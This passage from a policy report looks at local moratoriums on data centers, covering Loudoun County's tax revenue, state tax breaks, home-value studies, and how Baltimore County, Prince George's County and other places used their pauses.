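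The new figure covers fewer industries, so it should be compared with the 500 information jobs, not the 4,400, but it is still much lower than 500. Comparing built projects with canceled ones is also a better method, because developers had chosen the locations of both. The estimate is uncertain because there were only 52 canceled projects, but a rural council should not count on many jobs beyond those at the site.

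### The worry that AI will replace workers

Some residents worry that the AI running in data centers will replace workers, but this does not seem to be one of the most common objections at hearings. Yue and Zeng report that the leading concerns in a database of more than 1,200 local actions since early 2024 were grid capacity, water and transparency. Doleatto's account of the North Port hearing lists many objections, but not this one.

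A local pause could do very little about job losses from AI, because a company in a town without data centers can use AI that runs in another state. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed national pause is aimed more directly at the problem, since it would last until Congress passes a law that includes protections for workers. Companies could still use data centers abroad, however, unless Congress also restricted that.

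### How a data center pays local tax

A data center's owner can owe property tax on the land and buildings and a separate tax on the equipment inside. In Loudoun County, Virginia, the rates are $0.805 per $100 of assessed value for real estate and $4.15 for data center equipment, according to Blue Ridge Leader. At those rates, the owner would owe $805,000 a year on a building assessed at $100 million and $4.15 million on servers assessed at the same amount.

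Servers lose value quickly, so revenue from the equipment tax falls unless the operator keeps replacing them. Local officials can also change the rate. Prince William County (2025), next to Loudoun, raised its rate on computer equipment from $2.15 to $3.70 in 2024 and then decided to raise it to $4.15. Some states, including New York and Ohio, generally do not tax business equipment at all, so a town there cannot expect revenue like Loudoun's, about two-thirds of which comes from equipment.

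Data centers also need few public services because they add hardly any schoolchildren or traffic. According to City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, Loudoun estimates that it spends about 4 cents on services for every dollar of tax data centers pay, compared with 25 cents for typical commercial property. The estimate covers only the county's own spending, so it excludes grid upgrades that people pay for through their electric bills.

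### Loudoun County's revenue and its dependence

Loudoun is the strongest case for data centers as a source of revenue. For fiscal year 2027, the county expected to collect $417 million in tax on data center real estate and $879 million on equipment, which together make up about 45 percent of its tax revenue. This data center revenue is more than the county spends on everything except schools. The data centers take up only about 3 percent of its land.

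Homeowners have benefited too. *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (2025), by county official Buddy Rizer, shows that the real estate tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal year 2012 to $0.805 in 2026. On a house assessed at $700,000, the lower rate reduces the tax by $3,360 a year. Bills can still rise when houses gain value, and Blue Ridge Leader reported that the average homeowner's bill would go up by about $141 in 2026.

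But the county now depends heavily on one industry. The Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, calculates in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) that data centers supply 69 percent of the growth in tax revenue and make up 71 percent of business property. Spending by county departments has grown an average of 10 percent a year since fiscal year 2023. The coalition wants spending to grow more slowly and would use extra data center revenue to reduce borrowing.

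Loudoun County once overestimated its revenue because operators, slowed mainly by problems with the grid, upgraded their equipment later than expected, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. The county has since put tens of millions of dollars a year into a reserve. A 10 percent drop in data center revenue would cost it about $130 million a year.

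The industry group NetChoice cites an analysis that found a typical Loudoun homeowner would owe about $5,800 more a year in taxes without data centers. NetChoice offers this as evidence of the data centers' value, but it also indicates how much homeowners' taxes could rise if the industry declined.

Homeowners' taxes may not fall elsewhere. According to Marek's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*, Realtor.com found that tax rates near large data centers dipped for two years after the centers opened, then rose to about 7 percent above where they started. Rates in similar areas fell slightly, but the study could not show that data centers caused the difference.

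### Loudoun's revenue after tax breaks

Virginia exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. The exemption cost the state about $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, or $1.9 billion including local sales tax, according to AIER's *Plan of Record*, which takes the figures from the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First.

Loudoun has about 200 of the state's roughly 340 data centers, or 59 percent. The table is based on the assumptions that Loudoun accounts for the same share of the exemption and that each of its data centers has 50 permanent workers.

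| Step | Counting local taxes only | Counting state and local taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Property and equipment tax collected | $1,296 million | $1,296 million |
| Sales tax forgone | $176 million | $1,118 million |
| Remainder | $1,120 million | $178 million |
| Per permanent job (10,000) | $112,000 | $17,800 |
| Per Loudoun resident (440,000) | About $2,550 | About $400 |

The calculation is rough because it uses revenue for 2027 but the exemption for 2025, and leaves out other taxes, such as those on workers' wages. Still, it shows why a county and its state can disagree about data centers. Loudoun keeps the property and equipment taxes, while taxpayers across Virginia bear most of the cost of the exemption.

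The state and local column is also based on the assumption that the data centers would have come without the tax break. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the exempted investment would not have come without it, according to SDIA's *Loudon Tax Incentives*. If that is right, Virginia could not have collected most of the tax counted as forgone. But AIER cites a review of 34 estimates in which business incentives typically changed only about 12 percent of location decisions.

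Loudoun's true figure is probably well below 90 percent, because the county already had fiber lines, available power and a trained workforce. Tax breaks may matter more for some kinds of data centers than others. Brookings found that incentives equaled about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, but 62 percent in counties with colocation centers, which rent space to other companies.

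JLARC found in 2025 that each dollar exempted brought back about 48 cents in other state revenue. At that rate, the $1.6 billion exemption had a net cost of about $830 million, or $55,000 a year for each of Virginia's 15,000 operations jobs.

### How states have changed their tax breaks

At least 35 states offer tax breaks designed for data centers, according to Bahar and Wright's May draft. In 2025 some were still expanding them. Kansas created a sales tax exemption, and Minnesota extended its exemption for equipment but ended the one for electricity. By 2026 more states were scaling them back.

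Arizona had offered data centers an exemption from state and local sales tax on qualifying equipment for up to ten years. Its 2026 budget stopped new applications from July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2029, but data centers that had already qualified keep the exemption, according to KPMG's *This Week in State Tax* (2026). Applications will resume in July 2029 unless lawmakers act. Governor Katie Hobbs had wanted to repeal the exemption.

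Estimates of Arizona's savings from freezing data center subsidies differ. Lawmakers expected about $38 million a year, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona faces full federal tax conformity* (2026), while Axios' *Bipartisan budget includes Trump tax cuts and data center subsidy moratorium* (2026) gives $57 million through 2029. Savings may start small because the freeze affects only new data centers.

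Virginia's state Senate tried to repeal the exemption, which delayed the budget, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. Lawmakers kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity from July 2026 through June 2028. A 100 MW data center running nonstop would owe about $9.6 million a year. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. A legislative panel is due to recommend further changes by December 15.

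Tech Newsday's *Arizona freezes new data center tax breaks for three years* reports that Ohio and Illinois have also paused new tax exemptions for data centers. Maine's governor signed a law barring state tax incentives for data centers. Ending a tax break reduces the public cost of the data centers that still get built.

### Nearby home values

Studies of home prices reach different results partly because some look at whole counties and others only at homes close to a data center. *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (The Close, 2026) summarizes several of these studies. Other evidence comes from *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026) and *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (Schar School of Policy and Government, 2025).

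| Study | Comparison | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | Homes within 1.5 miles and homes 5 to 10 miles away, in Virginia and Texas | None on average; 1.3 to 1.8 percent lower near mid-size and large data centers |
| National study in The Close | Homes near hyperscale data centers | 6.8 percent lower, fading beyond about 9 miles |
| Realtor.com, in Marek | ZIP codes with and without a new large data center | 1 percent higher in the first year, gone by the second |
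| Schar School | Northern Virginia homes sold in 2023, by distance | Higher near data centers |
| Brookings | Areas with built projects and areas with canceled ones | 2 to 5 percent higher |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties with more and less data center growth | Higher |

Home prices can rise across a county while those near the data center fall behind, because jobs and tax revenue benefit a wide area but noise and an ugly view affect the closest homes most. Liu's study compares homes within the same area, so it would not detect a countywide increase. The county studies would miss a decline on a few streets.

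The Northern Virginia result is weak evidence that data centers raise home prices, because they may be in places that buyers already wanted, close to jobs and main roads. Liu's comparison is more useful to a neighbor, and so is the national study if its larger estimate proves correct. On a $400,000 home, Liu's estimate for bigger data centers would mean a loss of $5,200 to $7,200, and the national study's estimate would mean a loss of $27,200.

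Real estate agents are also split. In a National Association of Realtors survey, 25 percent saw a positive effect on nearby home values and 22 percent saw a negative one. Large data centers may lower nearby home values, but the evidence does not support that claim for data centers in general.

### What a community loses by waiting

When Lansing, Michigan, considered a 182-day pause, Jason Brown of the union UA Local 333 said it made the city seem unwilling to hear new ideas for growth. Brad Clark, a resident, accepted that the city needed time to write rules but warned that it would lose investment and tax revenue if it used the pause to exclude data centers. Councilmember Ryan Kost replied that many nearby communities had done the same, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*. The council voted 7–1 to adopt the pause.

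The loss in tax revenue depends on whether the developer waits or leaves. Loudoun's data centers each pay about $6.5 million a year on average. If a similar project opened six months late, the town would lose about $3.2 million once. If the developer left for good, the town would lose $6.5 million every year, though it could still find another use for the land.

Construction workers lose pay if a project stops and they cannot find other work. Chmura cites an estimate that the US construction industry needed 349,000 more workers in 2026, so most likely many would find work, but it might be far from home. Steady construction in Loudoun gave electricians what a union official called "six-figure blue-collar jobs" close to where they live.

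Some evidence suggests that opposition drives investment away. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) examined 46 canceled, stalled or withdrawn projects and estimated that local opposition had cost more than $170 billion in announced investment. That figure overstates what the towns lost, because much of the money would have been spent on chips made elsewhere. It also covers all kinds of opposition, not just moratoriums. SemiAnalysis, which looked specifically at moratoriums, expected them to delay only three projects.

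The best evidence on lost jobs is Brookings' comparison with canceled projects, which suggests that a community misses out on about 100 to 200 jobs when a large data center is not built. The lost tax revenue may matter more to a small town. In a town of 5,000 people, $6.5 million a year in tax revenue would be $1,300 per resident, if the state taxes equipment as Virginia does and the town has not exempted the data center.

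## What Baltimore County and others did with the time

Baltimore County, Maryland, paused data center permits in February 2026 so its Planning Board could study data centers. By mid-July the county had a 51-page draft report, according to The Banner (2026), a nonprofit news outlet in Baltimore. In September the county council extended the pause by a year without having acted on the report's recommendations. Other governments have used a pause to write rules or prepare a ban, and some are still waiting for a study.

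### The 2024 bill and the Woodlawn site

Only 18 months before the pause, the council had voted to allow data centers in parts of the county. In the summer of 2024, the county was trying to buy the site of a former power plant in Middle River for a park. Councilman David Marks proposed zoning changes that let the landowners keep about 30 acres for battery storage, and his bill also allowed the data centers. It passed 6–1, with Izzy Patoka opposed.

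Some members later told The Banner that they had not understood the industry well. Julian Jones said he had followed the council's custom of deferring to colleagues on zoning in their own districts. Marks said the aim had been to preserve open space and that "no one was thinking about data centers."

The bill allowed data centers only east of Pulaski Highway and south of Liberty Road. Opponents said this steered the facilities into lower-income and minority communities that already had more than their share of pollution. One of those communities was Woodlawn, on the west side, where Security Land & Development wanted to build a 150 MW data center on the 42-acre site of a vacant Social Security building. The company also planned to donate five acres to Baltimore Gas and Electric for a substation. About 100 residents came to a meeting at Woodlawn High School in December 2025 to oppose the project,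 which had no publicly named operator and no permit applications.

### The terms of the pause

Pat Young, whose district includes the site, had voted for the 2024 bill. On January 5 he introduced Bill 3-26 to stop the county from issuing data center permits, and the council passed it unanimously on February 2. The pause applied retroactively from the day he introduced the bill, according to *Maryland Moratoria*, a page in Bommarito's collection of local pauses.

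The bill required the Planning Board to study the environmental and economic effects of data centers, hold a public hearing, and recommend rules on zoning and permits by October 1. The pause would end 90 days after the council received the study, and no later than January 1, 2027. If the board had delivered the study on October 1, the pause would have ended on December 30, so the council had about three months to turn the recommendations into law.

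The Woodlawn developer's lawyer, Christopher Mudd, asked for a shorter pause, as did the Maryland Tech Council, other trade groups and labor unions. Mudd said his client was close to an agreement with an operator. Patoka proposed an amendment to end the pause on August 30, but it failed 5–2, The Banner reported. The longer schedule proved more realistic, since the board did not hold a hearing on its draft until September 3. A tighter deadline might have made the county work faster, but it would have left the council very little time to act.

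Marks and Patoka also introduced a bill to repeal the 2024 data center provisions, with a final vote scheduled for February 17. Repeal alone would leave the zoning code without rules on where data centers can go, which does not always keep them out. Phoenix treated them like offices for years because its code did not mention them.

### What residents and businesses told the board

More than 50 people spoke at the Planning Board's first hearing, on May 21. Joshua Long, an organizer who lives in Woodlawn, told the local television station WMAR-2 News that developers were choosing minority areas where a data center could add to pollution and health problems. *‘Communities First, Not Big Tech’*, published by CCAN Action Fund, a climate group that campaigned against the project, quotes a parent worried about power bills, polluted streams, and noise and heat where children play.

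One supporter at the hearing argued that if the county was going to suffer the costs of data centers anyway, it should also get the benefits, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County residents weigh in on potential data centers at public hearing*. That argument fits the evidence on electric bills, because the county is in PJM's market and refusing the Woodlawn project would not protect residents from higher capacity prices caused by data centers in Virginia. But hosting the project would add noise and possibly generator exhaust, mostly affecting its neighbors, while the tax revenue would go to the whole county.

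### The draft recommendations

The draft the Planning Board received on July 16 would allow data centers under much stricter conditions than the 2024 bill. The table combines details from The Banner and WMAR-2 News' *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations*.

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Location | Mainly industrial areas, with none on farmland or outside the Urban-Rural Demarcation Line |
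| Distance | None within 750 feet of homes, or near schools, parks and day cares |
| Approval | No by-right approval, and an extra public meeting before a developer submits a concept plan |
| Overburdened and underserved communities | Case-by-case review by an administrative law judge |
| Noise | A 55-decibel limit |
| Power and water | Proof that utilities have enough capacity, and minimal water use |
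| Environmental harm | An agreement with the county on how the developer will reduce it |
| Money | No county incentives, and possible contracts to support job training, climate projects and other local priorities |

The demarcation line separates the part of the county with public water and sewer service from its rural areas.

The noise limit could matter more than the 750-foot setback. A bank of cooling fans that produces 75 decibels at 100 feet would produce about 57 at 750 feet, and ten such banks would produce about 67. A large campus that met the setback would therefore still need quieter equipment, barriers or more distance to meet the noise limit.

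The draft also found that data centers had raised energy bills and would keep doing so for at least three years. That is consistent with PJM's auctions, which have already set capacity prices through May 2029. WMAR-2 News reported that the draft estimated a data center could use more than 500,000 gallons of water. If that is a daily figure, it is about four times the median in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, and fits a large user or a hot day better than a typical data center.

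Danita Tolson of the Baltimore County NAACP called the report a great start but wanted the county to consider sites outside minority communities. Limiting data centers to industrial land could work against that. It protects farms and most neighborhoods, but may concentrate new projects near people who already live beside industry. The judge's review is meant to address this project by project, and its value would depend on what the judge can refuse.

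### Why the council extended the pause

On the day the draft came out, Marks proposed a six-month extension. The council was about to grow from seven seats to nine, with new members taking office in December, and Young, Jones and Patoka had given up their seats to run for county executive. Marks said a lame-duck council "probably shouldn't be rushing through" such a complex issue. Council Chair Mike Ertel agreed that the new members should have more time. Seven of the nine Democratic candidates for the council wanted a full year.

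By early September the proposed extension had grown to a year as well. Kelly Schulz, who heads the Maryland Tech Council, told WMAR-2 News that this was premature because the County Council did not yet have the board's report. She wanted council members to answer residents' questions without extending the moratorium. Her objection to the timing was fair, though members had been able to read the draft since July.

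On September 3, residents packed another Planning Board hearing to oppose data centers (CBS News, 2026, *Baltimore County residents speak out against data centers at public hearing*). The board planned a September 17 vote on its report. On September 22, the council passed the one-year extension (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*).

CBS News' *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027* (2026) describes the extension as running through the end of 2027. The council also had to change the 90-day rule, because the board's report was due on October 1 and the pause would otherwise still have ended around New Year.

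The extension took away the pressure to legislate in the fall. Baltimore County Council's *Pending Legislation* (2026) lists 22 bills that members introduced in October, none of which mentions data centers in its title. Half are changes to the zoning regulations, on subjects including car washes, farm wineries and landscaping around battery storage.

Bills introduced on October 19 were due for a final vote four weeks later, on November 16. The old council could have passed data center rules before January if its members had agreed on them. Leaving the decision to the new council, which would have to live with the rules, was reasonable, but it was a political choice. The county's procedures did not require an extra year.

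### The state report due on September 1

Maryland was doing its own study at the same time. In 2025 the legislature overrode Governor Wes Moore's veto of a bill ordering the study, which was estimated to cost $502,000. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025), the Department of the Environment, the Maryland Energy Administration and the University of Maryland's business school would study the environmental, energy and economic effects. The Department of Legislative Services would then combine their work into a final report for the governor and the General Assembly.

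The state's report was due on September 1, 2026, but it is unclear whether it arrived on time. The Baltimore County draft came out six weeks before the deadline, so it could not have relied on the finished report. If the state met its deadline, the county board had September to compare the draft with the report.

Other Maryland governments also had the state study in mind. The BayNet's *Planning Commission Delays Action On Data Center Zoning In Charles County* reports that a commissioner asked whether the county should wait for the study before changing its zoning. A statewide study can address questions about the grid that no county can answer alone, but it probably cannot settle how far a data center should be from a particular neighborhood in Charles County. A council that waits for a state study should identify the question it needs the study to answer and work on the others in the meantime.

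Moore, who has tried to attract data centers, also set up a task force in his office and a public dashboard of projects, The Banner reported. A county could use the dashboard to see whether a developer it has turned away is looking elsewhere in Maryland.

### Prince George's County and its neighbors

Prince George's County, outside Washington, D.C., has extended its pause twice. The council first adopted it on September 16, 2025, for 180 days or until it passed comprehensive legislation. An executive order in January 2026 extended the pause through June. On July 7 the council approved two more years, according to WTOP News' *Prince George’s Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026). If the pause runs the full term, it will have lasted almost three years.

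Prince George's County had already done much of the research. A report by the Prince George's County Planning Department (2025) describes a public engagement effort on the benefits and effects of data centers, and the county's task force made 14 recommendations that November. When the council passed a two-year moratorium eight months later, it cited environmental concerns and the need for more research into long-term effects, according to AFRO American Newspapers' *Prince George's County Council passes two-year moratorium on data center development* (2026).

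Council Chair Krystal Oriadha, who sponsored the new pause, told Spotlight PA (2026) that she supported a full ban and that two years was a compromise. That compromise helps explain the pause's length better than the research does. Some opponents, who also wanted a ban, had called the earlier extension a stalling tactic to get officials past the June primary.

Montgomery County also bargained over the length of its pause. One member wanted two years, another wanted six months, and a committee settled on 18 months, The Banner reported. The county was waiting for studies, but because the length was a compromise, it is weak evidence of how much time the work needs.

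In December 2025, Frederick County's council voted 5–2 for a plan that would allow data centers on 2,600 acres near Adamstown (WTOP News, *Frederick County Council approves proposal that could lead to more data centers*, 2025). In early July 2026, the county halted new data center development after a state supreme court ruling that week (Gibson, *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development*, 2026).

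Howard County paused data center development until November 2, 2027 and created a task force, while builders warned about the signal this would send to the market. The Banner reports that the county collected only about $552,000 from data centers in the 2025 tax year, so it has far less revenue at stake than Loudoun County, Virginia. Harford County considered a pause but adopted the state's first county ban. County Executive Bob Cassilly said his administration had already studied the effects elsewhere and concluded that data centers did not belong in Harford.

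Baltimore City matched the length of its pause to the planned work more closely than most places did. In May, its council passed a one-year pause on data centers of 10 MW or more and ordered a nine-month study, according to Baltimore Fishbowl (2026). That leaves three months to act on the findings if the study starts promptly.

### How pauses ended elsewhere

Charlotte, North Carolina, originally paused new data center developments for 150 days, and the October extension could bring the total to 497. The vote was unanimous, and council members said they were waiting for several things, mainly state action, before making permanent changes, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). North Carolina requires new facts to justify an extension, and a developer could argue that the state's failure to act is not new because the city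 faced the same situation in June.

Groton, Connecticut, followed its one-year pause on data centers above 5,000 square feet with a permanent ban on those of 12,500 square feet or larger. At hyperscale power densities, a 12,500-square-foot building would draw about 2.5 to 5 MW. Groton therefore loosened the limit for modest data centers while still excluding the large ones that most worry other towns.

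Statesboro, Georgia, adopted detailed rules while the surrounding county, Bulloch, kept its pause. Developers can now find out what the city requires, but must wait if their site is outside the city limits. This could lead them to ask the city to annex their sites, so Statesboro's rules may govern projects the county had expected to decide on.

| Place | First pause | What followed | Total time |
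|---|---|---|---|
| Mason, Michigan | 90 days | New zoning district | Under five weeks |
| Sumter County, South Carolina | 60 days | New standards | 126 days from the pause to the standards |
| Groton, Connecticut | One year | Ban above 12,500 square feet | Permanent |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150 days | Extension | Up to 16 months |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | 100 days | Several extensions | About 20 months |
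| Baltimore County, Maryland | Up to 11 months | One-year extension | About 23 months |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | 180 days | Two extensions | Up to 34 months |

Mason finished its ordinance quickly, but the council repealed it after residents petitioned against it as too weak. Baltimore County has taken much longer, but it has held two hearings, and residents had a draft to respond to at the second.

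### What happened to the projects

The Woodlawn developer cannot get permits before the end of 2027 unless the county lifts its pause early. The developer filed nothing before the pause began, so it has little basis to claim a right to build under the old rules. In Montgomery County, the developer of a planned campus in Dickerson said he was disappointed by the council's decision and called the site a unique chance for redevelopment.

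Projects further along have often continued. Crews were building a data center near Adamstown in February, months before Frederick County's new pause (The BayNet, 2026). The table adds projects from other states, including some that faced no pause.

| Project | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Woodlawn, Maryland | Delayed until at least 2028, unless the pause ends early | Pause, though it also had no announced operator |
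| Deep Park in North Port, Florida | Not approved by mid-November | Gaps in the application, with a pause also under consideration |
| Monterey Park, California | Withdrawn | Local opposition, before the vote on a ban |
| Project Blue near Tucson, Arizona | Continued with county approval | City's refusal |
| Oracle campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin | Under construction in November | Referendum did not stop it |
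| QTS campus in York County, South Carolina | Already under construction when the pause was proposed | Earlier approval |

Several of these outcomes would look like victories or failures of the moratorium movement in a national total, though moratoriums did not cause them. A pause in Tucson, for example, would not have kept the county from approving Project Blue. Residents had stalled a data center proposal at Landover Mall in Prince George's County before Baltimore County voted on its first pause.

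### What the national totals measure

Carbon Direct's estimate of more than $170 billion and Data Center Watch's older estimate of $64 billion both add up the announced value of projects in trouble. They show how much planned investment has met resistance, but they count a $10 billion project in full whether it has been canceled or delayed by six months.

SemiAnalysis came closer to measuring the effect of pauses by checking each project. It expected three projects to be late, and they account for about 11 percent of the capacity planned in places with a moratorium.

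None of these studies compares projects in places that paused with similar projects in places that did not, so it is hard to separate the effect of a pause from other things that stop a data center, such as a late grid connection, a missing tenant or a shortage of money. If nobody ever builds in Woodlawn, for example, the pause will be one plausible cause, but so will the lack of an operator and two years of opposition.

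A better study could follow projects in towns where a pause passed by one vote and in towns where it failed by one. Those two groups would probably be more alike than towns with and without pauses are in general. Researchers would need to record proposals before the vote, including those that developers discussed with officials but never filed. Nondisclosure agreements make the unfiled proposals hard to record.

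### Signs that a council is using the time

The best early evidence that a county is using the time well is a document that residents can read and criticize. Baltimore County produced one in less than six months, with specific distances and limits, and held a hearing on it. The next step is a bill, because a study alone does not change what developers may build once the pause ends.

"We need more research" could justify any number of extensions to a moratorium, whereas residents can check a reason such as "The utility's load study is due in March, and we need it to set the power threshold." A council waiting for the state can still finish its own rules on noise and setbacks, and set a date after which it will act without the state.

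An extension should be as long as the remaining work requires. Six months might have been enough for Baltimore County's new members to read a 51-page report, hold another hearing and vote. A year is easier to defend if they use it to settle something the draft left open, such as how to keep industrial zoning from concentrating every project in the same few neighborhoods, than if the first bill doesn't appear until November 2027.

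Some councils extend a pause because a majority wants a ban but won't vote for one, or fears losing in court. Developers then keep paying to hold land they may never be able to use, and residents have to organize again before every deadline. Harford County's ban is harsher than anything its neighbors have done, but developers there know they can't build data centers.
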